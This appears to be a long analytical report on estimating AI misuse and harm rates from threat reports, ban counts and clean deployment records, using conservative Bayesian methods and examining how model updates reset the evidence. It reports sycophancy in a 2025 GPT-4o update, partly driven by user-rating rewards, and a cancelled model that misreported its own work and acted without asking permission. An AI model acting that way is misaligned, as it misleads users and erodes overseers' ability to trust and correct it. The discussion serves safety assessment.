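OpenAI rates influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) put a Chinese campaign against American tariffs and technology policies in Category One, which is for activity that stays on one platform. A Russian campaign in October was the first Category Five campaign that OpenAI had disrupted. ChatGPT seems to have played a fairly small part in it, since the operators mainly used it to write reports to a superior. *OpenAI says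 it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the material published by the campaign's centre was original research by local staff who didn't know they were working for Russians. A high score therefore doesn't show that AI made a campaign spread.

Google rates AI-enabled attacks by how much of the work AI did. Mancini (2026, *Google*) reports that Google's analysts now put the threat at Stage 5, where AI carries out several steps of an attack with at least one human operator involved. An attack could be rated Stage 5 without doing any damage.

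Some of the evidence also comes from the attackers. Anthropic's report describes intruders at an energy company who claimed they could remotely control the chargers in customers' homes. They were demanding a ransom, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

To calculate a misuse rate, you need to know how many accounts the developer examined and how many of them were misusing the model. The threat reports provide neither number. OpenAI's June report doesn't even give the number of accounts in the two groups the company banned.

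Developers also choose cases that are interesting. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. A report might leave out a hundred routine scams and spend several pages on one new kind of espionage. If the next edition describes twice as many espionage cases, espionage may have become more common, or more of the cases may have been interesting enough to include.

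AI companies sometimes publish totals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. That is about two a month, but this rate measures how fast OpenAI completes and publishes investigations rather than how often AI is misused.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Of these, 67.3%, or about 560, had used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malware. That percentage is a share of the banned accounts, not of all Claude users. It isn't a reliable estimate for all malicious users either, because malware may be easier to recognise than other misuse. The 832 accounts would be one in 12,000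 if Claude had ten million accounts and one in 120,000 if it had a hundred million.

The number of accounts is also a poor measure of how many people or campaigns are involved. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to copy the model behind ChatGPT. That is 18 times as many accounts as Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in a whole year.

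OpenAI has also reported that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, which mentions millions of scam checks a month. At that ratio, three million checks would imply at least a million uses for scams. The ratio probably understates scam use, because a scammer can hide their purpose by asking for help with a polite payment reminder, while someone checking a suspicious text message has no reason to hide theirs.

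### The people who don't get caught

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* reports that the company finds cases through its own detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. The reports miss anyone who escapes all of these, and some users are surely much more likely to be detected than others. Otto notes Google's finding that automated attack tools leave noisy traces. A careful hacker who only asks a chatbot for advice leaves far fewer traces, so published cases probably overrepresent noisy attacks.

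Criminals can also hide their misuse by using honest customers' accounts. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers stole an AI access key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Google has reported growing demand for stolen AI accounts, with prices more than doubling in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*.

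A ban doesn't necessarily stop the misuse either. In October 2025 OpenAI described a Russian influence operation that had come back and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for what appeared to be other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says malicious users may switch between models during their work. Some of those models have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, where no developer can monitor or ban the people using them. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises such models. If a developer's bans fell by half, misuse might have halved, detection might have got worse, or half the culprits might have moved to open models and carried on.

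The same problem affects findings of little or no misuse. Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Claude Fable and Mythos models apart from one case of copying. It credits safeguards that greatly limit their use for hacking, and it may well be right. But Anthropic released Fable for general use only in June 2026, near the end of the period, and the report doesn't say how much people used it. The rule of three divides 3 by the amount of use, so without that figure it can't put an upper limit on the rate of misuse.

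### An eightyfold rise in one count

Developers publish regular counts for one kind of misuse, child sexual abuse material. American law requires online companies to report any apparent material of this kind they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. WIRED reported in December 2025, using OpenAI's own figures, that the company sent the center 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025.

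As with entries in the AI Incident Database, a rise like this can come from more users, more misuse per user or better detection. The following invented example starts with 1,000 reports and quadruples one factor at a time, with the same result each time:

| What changes | Users | Misusers per million users | Share caught | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | 100 | 10% | 1,000 |
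| More users | 400 million | 100 | 10% | 4,000 |
| Better detection | 100 million | 100 | 40% | 4,000 |
| More misuse | 100 million | 400 | 10% | 4,000 |

In OpenAI's case, reports rose 79-fold while ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled, so reports per user rose about 20-fold. Better detection alone could explain that rise if OpenAI had gone from catching 5% of cases to catching all of them. If detection had not changed, misuse per user would have had to rise about 20-fold.

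The way OpenAI grouped its reports also changed. The 947 reports in 2024 covered 3,252 pieces of content, more than three each, whereas the 75,027 reports in 2025 covered 74,559 pieces, or about one each. The amount of reported content therefore rose only 23-fold, or just under sixfold per user. OpenAI said it had expanded its capacity to review cases and added more features that let people upload images. These changes probably account for a good part of the rise, but the published totals don't show how much.

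The totals also combine people who upload existing images with people who ask the model to produce abusive material. Both are serious, but only the requests are attempts to create such material with the model.

### What outsiders count

Governments count attacks rather than banned accounts, so their figures can include attackers who use open models or whom developers haven't caught. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September on 24 November 2026. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that security companies were tracking a rise too.

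The rise reported by the NCSC counts against Casado's December 2024 claim that AI models had had minimal effects on the threat landscape. Even if the claim was true then, it stopped being true within two years. But the NCSC gave no count, so nobody can calculate the size of the rise. It also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the increase in speed and scale came largely from freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The rise is therefore evidence about AI in general and doesn't show how much ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini contributed.

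Official counts can also lag behind events. Three weeks earlier, when the NCSC launched its annual report, officials were warning of a coming surge, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC later said the rise had been under way since September.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At the spring rate, it would have received at most about 107 in 16 days, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the roughly 720 extra reports.

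AI is a plausible cause of the rise, given the timing and the similar news from Britain. But the 830 reports are of breaches in general, and a company that finds an intruder in its network often can't tell whether a model helped. There may also have been far fewer attacks than reports. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers who broke into a single software provider took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. If every customer had reported the theft, that one attack would have produced about 200 reports. To attribute the rise to AI, investigators would have to check random samples of the spring and autumn breaches for the same traces of AI.

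### What would turn the reports into evidence of a rate?

Threat reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, because one well-documented case is enough. They also give a minimum count and often explain how the developer found the misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for example, describes an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger operation around a fake think tank.

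The reports can also reveal near misses. In May 2026, Google described an attacker who planned a wide-scale attack using an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes AI helped develop the exploit, and says in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that its discovery of the plan may have prevented the attack. A count of completed disasters would not include this episode, even though it could have led to serious harm.

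To estimate a rate, a developer would need to publish:

- the number of accounts and agent tasks it screened, for each model version
- every confirmed case by type, including the dull ones, counted in campaigns as well as accounts
- how many cases led to damage outside the service
- the dates when it changed its rules or detection tools
- how it first found each case, and which cases more than one method found independently

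The overlap between detection methods gives an estimate of the share of malicious accounts that each method catches. Suppose a developer's own tools catch 600 malicious accounts. Outside investigators, working separately, identify 100, of which the tools had already caught 30. The tools then seem to catch about 30% of malicious accounts, which puts the total at around 600 / 0.3 = 2,000. If the developer had screened ten million accounts, about one in 5,000 would be malicious.

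With only 100 outside cases, the total could be roughly 1,500 to 2,900. It could be higher if both methods tend to detect the same careless criminals, because the overlap would then overstate how well the tools detect misuse. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch, because some fish are easier to catch than others.

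## How does other evidence about a system change what the count proves?

The rule of three uses only the amount of use and the number of harms, but developers know more than that about their systems. Before a self-driving car carries passengers, its developers test it in simulators and check its emergency braking. Chatbot developers spend months before release trying to make their systems misbehave. An engineer who has good reason to think a system is safe should need a shorter harm-free record to be convinced than someone who knows nothing about it.

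An assessor can use Bayes' theorem to combine the deployment count with other evidence about the system. To do so, they must start with a prior distribution, which describes how likely they think each possible harm rate is, and this prior is difficult to justify.

### Why not just write down a prior?

Good simulator results might justify 90% confidence that a car causes fewer than one death per billion miles, but they are unlikely to show whether a rate of one death per ten billion miles is twice or five times as likely as one per two billion. A full prior has to specify all these relative likelihoods, so people usually pick a curve that is easy to calculate with and end up with beliefs they never meant to express. Data from many failures would soon outweigh these accidental beliefs, but with few failures or none, the beliefs can determine the answer. After one period without failure, Littlewood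 and Strigini's prior gave a 50% chance of surviving another period of the same length, while a different prior gave 71%.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much other evidence can change what the count proves. They consider software that responds to separate demands, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. An assessor who starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely must see the software handle 4,602 demands without failure before being 99% confident that it will handle the next 46.

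Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior gave to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the most pessimistic prior that fits those three probabilities, the software needs 46,861 demands without a failure, about 42,000 more than with the exact shape of the original prior.

### One stated belief and the worst case for the rest

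The cautious calculation in that comparison is conservative Bayesian inference, the method behind the earlier example of a car's safety monitor. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to deaths caused by self-driving cars. Their assessor states only three things:

- a target, ε, which is the death rate per mile that the engineers aimed for
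- the prior confidence, θ, which is the probability, before any driving on public roads, that the car meets the target
- a floor, below which no car's death rate could fall, because tyres burst and engines fail even if the software is perfect

The assessor wants to claim that the death rate is no higher than some value p, after n miles with k deaths. Infinitely many priors fit the three statements. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst of them puts all its belief on just two rates. It gives probability θ to a good car with a rate x₁, somewhere between the floor and the target, and 1 − θ to a bad car with a rate x₃, at or just above p. Updating that prior on the record gives the lowest confidence in the claim that the assessor's beliefs allow:

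θx₁^k(1 − x₁)^(n−k) / [θx₁^k(1 − x₁)^(n−k) + (1 − θ)x₃^k(1 − x₃)^(n−k)].

The numerator is the prior confidence that the car is good multiplied by the good car's chance of producing this record. The denominator is that product plus the corresponding product for the bad car.

If nobody has died, k is 0 and the worst case is easy to find. A pessimist sets x₁ equal to the target, because a good car that only just qualifies is the least likely to have a clean record. The pessimist also puts x₃ right next to p, because a car that is only just bad is the most likely to have one. The odds on the good car start at θ/(1 − θ), and each clean mile multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), which is very slightly more than one. To reach a confidence of c, the car must therefore drive about

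n = ln([c/(1 − c)] / [θ/(1 − θ)]) / (p − ε)

miles without a death.

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the target to a hundredth of that. For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. If θ is 0.9, they start at 9 to 1 and must grow by a factor of 2.1 (logarithm 0.75), which takes 69 million miles. If θ is 0.1, they start at 1 to 9 and must grow by a factor of 171 (logarithm 5.1), which takes 476 million miles. If θ is 0.5, the formula gives 273 million miles, almost the same as the classical 275 million.

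The reduction from 275 million to 69 million miles depends on a strong starting belief. A θ of 0.9 means 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The 69 million miles then raise confidence in a weaker claim, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, from 90% to 95%, so someone who started at 95% would need no test miles.

The logarithm in the formula takes the place of the 3 in the rule of three, so the method is easy to apply to the chatbot with a billion conversations a day and 60 days without a catastrophe. Suppose its target is one catastrophe in two trillion conversations, a hundredth of the upper limit given by the count alone.

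| Evidence used | 95% ceiling on catastrophes per year |
|---|---|
| Clean record alone | 18 |
| Clean record and 10% prior confidence in the target | 31 |
| Clean record and 50% prior confidence | 18 |
| Clean record and 90% prior confidence | 5 |

Strong evidence of safety from other sources cuts the ceiling to about a quarter of what it would be from the count alone. An assessor who began with serious doubts should accept a ceiling higher than the count alone would give.

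### The limits of clean miles and the cost of one death

This calculation can't support a claim that the death rate is lower than the target, however far the car drives without a death. An assessor who is 90% confident that the rate is at or below the target hasn't said how far below it might be, so the most pessimistic prior consistent with that view puts the whole 90% exactly on the target. Claims close to the target also require a very large number of miles. With θ at 0.9, showing that the car is within twice its target rate would take almost seven billion miles without a death.

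Zhao and colleagues regard this limit as a strength, because it keeps the conclusion within what the assessor can justify. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) criticise it in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. If the stated belief concerns a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands, the calculation will never put the rate any lower, even after a billion demands without a failure, and they call such a prediction "neither useful nor credible". They propose continuing to test and simulate while the system is in use, so that the assessor can justify a stricter target or greater confidence in it.

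After a death, the most pessimistic assumption becomes that a good car would be almost perfect, with a death rate at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one per quadrillion miles. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is powerful evidence that this car is a bad one. Under their formula with θ at 0.9, one death raises the distance needed to show that the car is as safe as human drivers from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under the classical calculation, the distance rises only from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

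Even after 43 deaths, the conservative assessor needs 79 billion miles to be 95% confident of a death rate 20% below the human one, against about 5 billion in the classical calculation. Much of this difference comes from beliefs the assessor did not specify. After 43 deaths, few people would still think a car must be either bad or nearly perfect. An assessor who could justify a further belief, for example that a good car is unlikely to be a thousand times better than its target, would need fewer miles.

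A manufacturer might also redesign the car in response to a death. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that this could make the earlier data obsolete.

The worst prior also depends on the question. The two rates that minimise confidence in a claimed limit differ from the two that maximise the expected death rate. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing the worst prior from one question to answer the other gives an overly optimistic result.

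### How each safe stretch can justify a longer one

A regulator deciding whether to allow another year of driving needs a claim about that year, which is much easier to support than a claim about the death rate per mile. Bishop and colleagues work out how far into the future such a claim can extend. In the simplest version, the assessor states only the probability that the design has no dangerous faults, and therefore a mishap rate of zero. The analysis then assumes the worst case for the rest of the prior.

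Suppose that probability is 92% and a fleet of fixed size has operated for a year without a mishap. The other 8% covers faulty designs. The worst fault for a five-year forecast is mild enough to have stayed hidden so far but serious enough to show up later. It gives the fleet a 69% chance of a clean first year and then a 16% chance of five more clean years. The clean year reduces the probability of such a fault from 8% to

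(0.08 × 0.69) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.69) = 5.7%.

The chance of a mishap in the next five years is then 5.7% × 84%, or 4.8%. After only one clean year, the assessor can be 95% confident of five more. With Littlewood and Strigini's starting belief and no other evidence, that confidence would be 17%.

Shorter forecasts need much less prior confidence:

| Length of the next stretch, compared with the clean record | Prior confidence in a zero rate needed for 95% |
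|---|---|
| One twenty-fifth | 7% |
| One fifth | 50% |
| Equal | 82% |
| Five times | 92% |
| A hundred times | 95% |

In the last row, nearly all the confidence was there at the start, so the forecast depends little on experience. The middle of the table is the useful part, where an assessor can allow a limited amount of use, see whether it goes well and then allow more, which Bishop and colleagues call bootstrapping. For example, after five clean years, a mine that planned to run a fixed set of driverless trucks for 30 years could be confident about the remaining 25.

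But five years' worth of driving takes five years only if the fleet stays the same size. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. The total reaches six times its present value when the elapsed time is √6, or about 2.45, times as long, so one clean year covers only about the next 1.45 years.

A sudden expansion of a fleet can greatly shorten the period its clean record covers. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years before a factory starts adding ten a month. The clean record supports 600 vehicle-months of further operation, which the growing fleet uses up in about ten months, whereas the original five vehicles would have taken ten years. If the factory adds only three vehicles a month for the first year, the period covered never falls below about 15 months.

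Use of a popular chatbot can grow faster still. If use doubles every year, total use to date also roughly doubles every year and reaches six times its present value in about 2.6 years. That time is the same whether the clean record is four or forty years long, so a longer record doesn't extend the future period it covers.

The same arithmetic applies to a gradual release. If a developer gives a new model 1% of its traffic for 30 days without a mishap, the record covers five times that much use, or only a day and a half at full traffic. The developer could stay within the amount the record covers at each step by moving to 5% for the second month, 30% for the third and 100% for the fourth.

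The problem is that nobody can seriously be 92% confident that a chatbot will never contribute to a death. Bishop and colleagues don't expect such confidence in ordinary self-driving cars either, because those depend on machine learning. They suggest using confidence in a very low accident rate instead, if that rate would add almost nothing to the risk over the period in question. A rate of one accident in 100 million kilometres is low enough for a few test cars, because at that rate they would have only a 1% chance of an accident in a million kilometres.

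For a chatbot with a billion conversations a day, keeping the added risk to 1% over a month would require a rate of about one mishap per three trillion conversations. Heavy use produces a long clean record quickly, but it also requires the assessor to start out confident that the rate is that low. In the version based on a zero rate, a single mishap disproves the belief that the rate is zero and reduces confidence in future safety to nothing.

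### Where could the prior confidence come from?

For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with how many of the similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe after long use. Simulated driving can then strengthen the belief that the car is safe. They put most of their hope in simple safety systems that stop the car without using machine learning, because engineers know how to verify those.

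Pre-release tests are the most plentiful evidence about a general-purpose AI model, but they are far too small to measure very low harm rates. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a model's harm rate is one in a million or one in a billion. If the model then answers 100,000 realistic prompts without a harmful output, the assessor's confidence in the lower rate should rise from 50% to about 52.5%. Tests that deliberately provoke failures can reveal more, but to estimate the harm rate in ordinary use from them, the assessor must know how much more often they cause failures than ordinary use does.

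Safeguards are more like the car's emergency brake. Some are simple enough to verify, such as software that gives a model no way to delete files. Others, such as a filter that tries to recognise dangerous biology questions, are much harder to check. Such a filter is usually a machine learning model itself, and a dangerous question is harder to define precisely than an obstacle ten metres ahead. Bishop and colleagues add that nobody can assess a safety monitor separately from the vehicle it monitors, because the vehicle determines which dangers the monitor has to catch. The same should be true of a filter and the model behind it.

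Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, could in principle provide evidence that doesn't depend on waiting for rare events. If researchers could show that a model lacked knowledge needed to cause a particular disaster, that would support a very low rate for that disaster. But to turn an inspection that found nothing alarming into a probability, they would need to know how often models that passed the same inspection later proved dangerous.

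A figure such as 0.9 needs that kind of history, and very little of it exists. By the logic behind the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% of similar systems meet their targets requires 29 similar systems, all of which met theirs. Each would need a record long enough to show this. AI developers have released far fewer comparable models than that, and each was in use for a short time before another replaced it.

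Engineers' confidence in their own work is weak evidence of safety. Bishop and colleagues recall that the control system of the first Ariane 5 rocket was expensive and carefully checked, yet was certain to destroy the rocket. Salako and Muhammad list the best way to turn varied evidence into partial priors as an open question. Until someone answers it, a developer who uses this method should publish the result for several values of θ, because raising θ from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the mileage sevenfold.

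### When a clean record counts against the system

So far the calculations have treated every mile, demand or conversation as an independent trial. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives a model for assessors who are unsure whether tests are independent. In the model, x is the chance that any one test fails, and λ is the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. The tests are independent if λ equals x. If λ is higher, failures tend to come in runs, and so do successes. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing any one test would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of them, so a longer clean record would add no information about it.

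If a conservative assessor has even a small suspicion of this kind, their confidence rises as clean tests accumulate, peaks and then falls towards zero. This is because a good but imperfect system should eventually fail. If its true rate is one failure in 100,000, it has about a one in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests. After that many clean tests, the assessor finds it more plausible that something is making the successes repeat. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may be unusually easy, or that failures are going undetected.

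A second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), gives an example with 100,000 failure-free tests and a target failure rate of one in 100,000. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in 21,000. If the assessor assigns just a 0.35% probability to the tests being positively correlated, that limit rises to about one in ten.

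This correction is far harsher than the sixfold one for repeated conversations with the same users, which assumed a known and mild correlation of 0.1. Here the pessimist can treat a vague doubt about independence as perfect correlation. Perfect correlation seems excessive for most harms, since a billion people type very different things, but it is a fair description of a kind of harm that nobody can notice.

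If an assessor believes the system might be perfect, confidence levels off instead of collapsing, because a perfect system would also pass every test. An assessor who is 70% sure that the system has no faults and gives a 5% probability to positive correlation can never be more than about 93% confident.

A few isolated failures can also help, because they rule out perfect correlation. If the assessor's initial doubts were modest, confidence can then approach certainty, but only after a great many more trials without failure. A handful of confirmed harms among billions of conversations can also be better evidence of a low harm rate than no confirmed harms, because they show that someone can detect them.

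## Does a model update reset the evidence?

The calculations so far, including the cautious ones, assume that a system stays the same while evidence about it accumulates, but popular chatbots change. If updates change little that matters, it is fair to add up the evidence from all of ChatGPT's years of use. If every update creates a new system, those years are a series of short records, most of them for models no longer in service. The failures that developers have documented after updates are mostly milder than the catastrophes and deaths at issue here, but they show how far an update can unintentionally shift a model's behaviour.

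### What an update can change

A developer can change a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), system prompt (its standing instructions), tools or safeguards without changing the rest.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update that changed both a model and the routing of conversations to it. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better. An automatic router had previously sent conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models, but after the update OpenAI began sending many of them to GPT-5 Instant instead. For anyone counting suicides, this replaced the most important part of the system, while the model kept a name that was already two months old. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational.

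New tools can change the risks even more, because a bad decision can then do more damage. Since 25 August 2026, ChatGPT Work has been able to complete tasks on some websites where the user has signed in, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. In November, OpenAI began letting some American subscribers have an agent pay with a saved card once they approve the purchase, according to its German-language release notes, *Versionshinweise*. Conversations from before these changes provide no evidence about how safely the model handles money or accounts.

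The users change too. GPT-6 Astra went first to a group of enterprise customers and only later to individual subscribers, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. Its earliest deployment record therefore came from people using it at work.

A model's name doesn't reliably identify the version in use. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 to give shorter and less flattering answers, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects companies' announcements. The update applied to people on the Free and Go plans and those who had not signed in. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change, so from that day at least two versions called GPT-6 were in use.

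### How long does a version last?

GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025, according to the news site 9to5Mac. By the launch of GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, OpenAI had introduced nine more version numbers, about one every 52 days. OpenAI soon removed older models from ChatGPT, although developers could often still use them through the API.

| Model | Arrived in ChatGPT | Left ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13 February 2026 |
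| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 11 March 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) |

GPT-5.6 Sol will have been available for 167 days when OpenAI retires it. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that some users are sorry to lose it and consider GPT-6.2 inferior. Even those 167 days cover more than one version, because in August OpenAI announced a "new GPT‑5.6 Sol" designed to make fewer factual mistakes.

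A model can change several times in a short period while keeping the same name. OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 five times between 10 January and 10 February 2026. On 10 January, it shortened the model's thinking time at two settings and accidentally did the same at a third, a mistake it didn't correct until 4 February.

### Does use build up faster than versions change?

Even a short deployment provides enough evidence for many claims. If a system handles a billion conversations a day and every harm is detected, three days without a harm put the harm rate below one in a billion conversations. A developer could discard the whole record at each release and re-establish that bound within a week.

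Harms that can occur only in rare situations take much longer to rule out. If only one conversation in a million could lead to a particular harm, as in the earlier example of requests about pathogens, then 1,000 conversations a day are relevant.

| Claim | Clean conversations needed | Time at a billion conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one harm in a billion conversations of any kind | 3 billion | 3 days |
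| Fewer than one failure in 10,000 relevant conversations | 30,000 relevant | 30 days |
| Fewer than one failure in a million relevant conversations | 3 million relevant | 3,000 days |

The last row comes to more than eight years. A version that lasted 167 days would have 167,000 relevant conversations, enough to put an upper limit of one in 56,000 on its failure rate if nothing went wrong. Lowering that limit to one in a million in the same time would take 18 billion conversations a day. OpenAI announced GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 and updated it 13 days later, which would be enough time only for a limit of one in 4,300.

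These times assume a single version handles all the traffic. A version with a tenth of the traffic would need ten times as long. If only 1% of failures were detected, every figure in the last column would be a hundred times higher.

Discarding the record at every update also keeps the ceiling on catastrophes too high. With constant use, the ceiling per year is 1,095 divided by the number of days on record without a catastrophe. If a developer restarted its record every 52 days, the ceiling could never fall below about 21 a year, even after decades without a catastrophe. Those decades would surely justify more confidence than that, so some of the old record should count. How much depends on how likely an update is to make the system more dangerous.

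### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year when OpenAI began releasing an update to it on 24 April 2025, finishing the next day. OpenAI's release note mentioned subtle changes that made the model more proactive.

The updated model was markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including for mental health.

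OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

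Before the update's release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and people in a small trial with real users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the good test and trial results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

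Heavy use then exposed the problem quickly. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

The speed of this reversal supports wide use as a way of finding faults, but it depended on sycophancy being common enough to show up in ordinary chats. A fault that appeared in one conversation in a million would have been much harder to notice in a weekend. The previous year of GPT-4o conversations could not have given any warning either, because the older versions were less sycophantic.

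Six weeks later OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The company intended the update to improve answer length, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content.

### Changes around an unchanged model

An AI system's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the weights.

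| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A lower default for how much the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction in the system prompt to write less | 16 April | 20 April |

The bug was in a feature meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the model continued working without a record of why it had started. Human and automated reviewers missed the bug, as did several kinds of test.

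Anthropic had spent several weeks testing the instruction to write less and had seen no decline. After the complaints, it ran broader tests, and one showed a 3% drop. The three changes affected different users at different times, so at first Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback.

These faults lowered the quality of code, which is not a serious harm. But developers also rely on system prompts to control more dangerous behaviour, as OpenAI did to curb GPT-4o's sycophancy, so a careless edit could do more damage than this one did.

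A new set of weights can also be less safe than the set it replaces. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the model was less lazy but had got worse at being honest about what it had done and at asking permission before pushing ahead with tasks. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The checks before release worked in this case, which is a reason to trust a released version more than an untested one, but the case also shows that nobody can assume a successor is at least as safe as its predecessor.

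### How much of the old record counts?

Zhao and colleagues extend their cautious method for self-driving cars to this problem. Their assessor wants to be 95% confident that a new version of a car is at least as safe as human drivers. As before, the assessor has a prior confidence θ of 0.9 that the old version meets its target ε, which is a hundredth of the death rate for human drivers. They add φ, the probability that the new version's death rate is no higher than the old version's.

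Zhao and colleagues prove that, if φ is greater than 1 − θ, the most pessimistic prior that fits these beliefs puts all its probability on three possibilities:

- Both versions exactly meet the target. This has probability θ + φ − 1.
- Both versions are just worse than human drivers. This has probability 1 − θ.
- The old version is almost perfect, with a death rate at the floor, f, and the new one is just worse than human drivers. This has probability 1 − φ.

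Let a be the clean miles driven by the old version, b the clean miles driven by the new one, and p the human death rate. The confidence in the new version is then G / (G + H + K), where

G = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)^(a+b)

H = (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(a+b)

K = (1 − φ)(1 − f)^a (1 − p)^b.

The old car's miles without a death make it less likely that both versions are dangerous, because a dangerous old version would probably have caused a death by now. They hardly change the probability that the old version was almost perfectly safe and the new one is dangerous, because an almost perfect old version would have had a clean record anyway. Only the new version's own miles can make that second possibility less likely.

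The old version needed 69 million clean miles to reach 95% confidence. The last column below gives Zhao and colleagues' results for the new version after those miles. The middle column comes from setting a = 0 in their formula.

| φ | Clean miles the new version needs if the old one has no record | If the old one has 69 million clean miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 million | 0 |
| 0.99 | 79 million | about 19 million |
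| 0.8 | 194 million | about 170 million |

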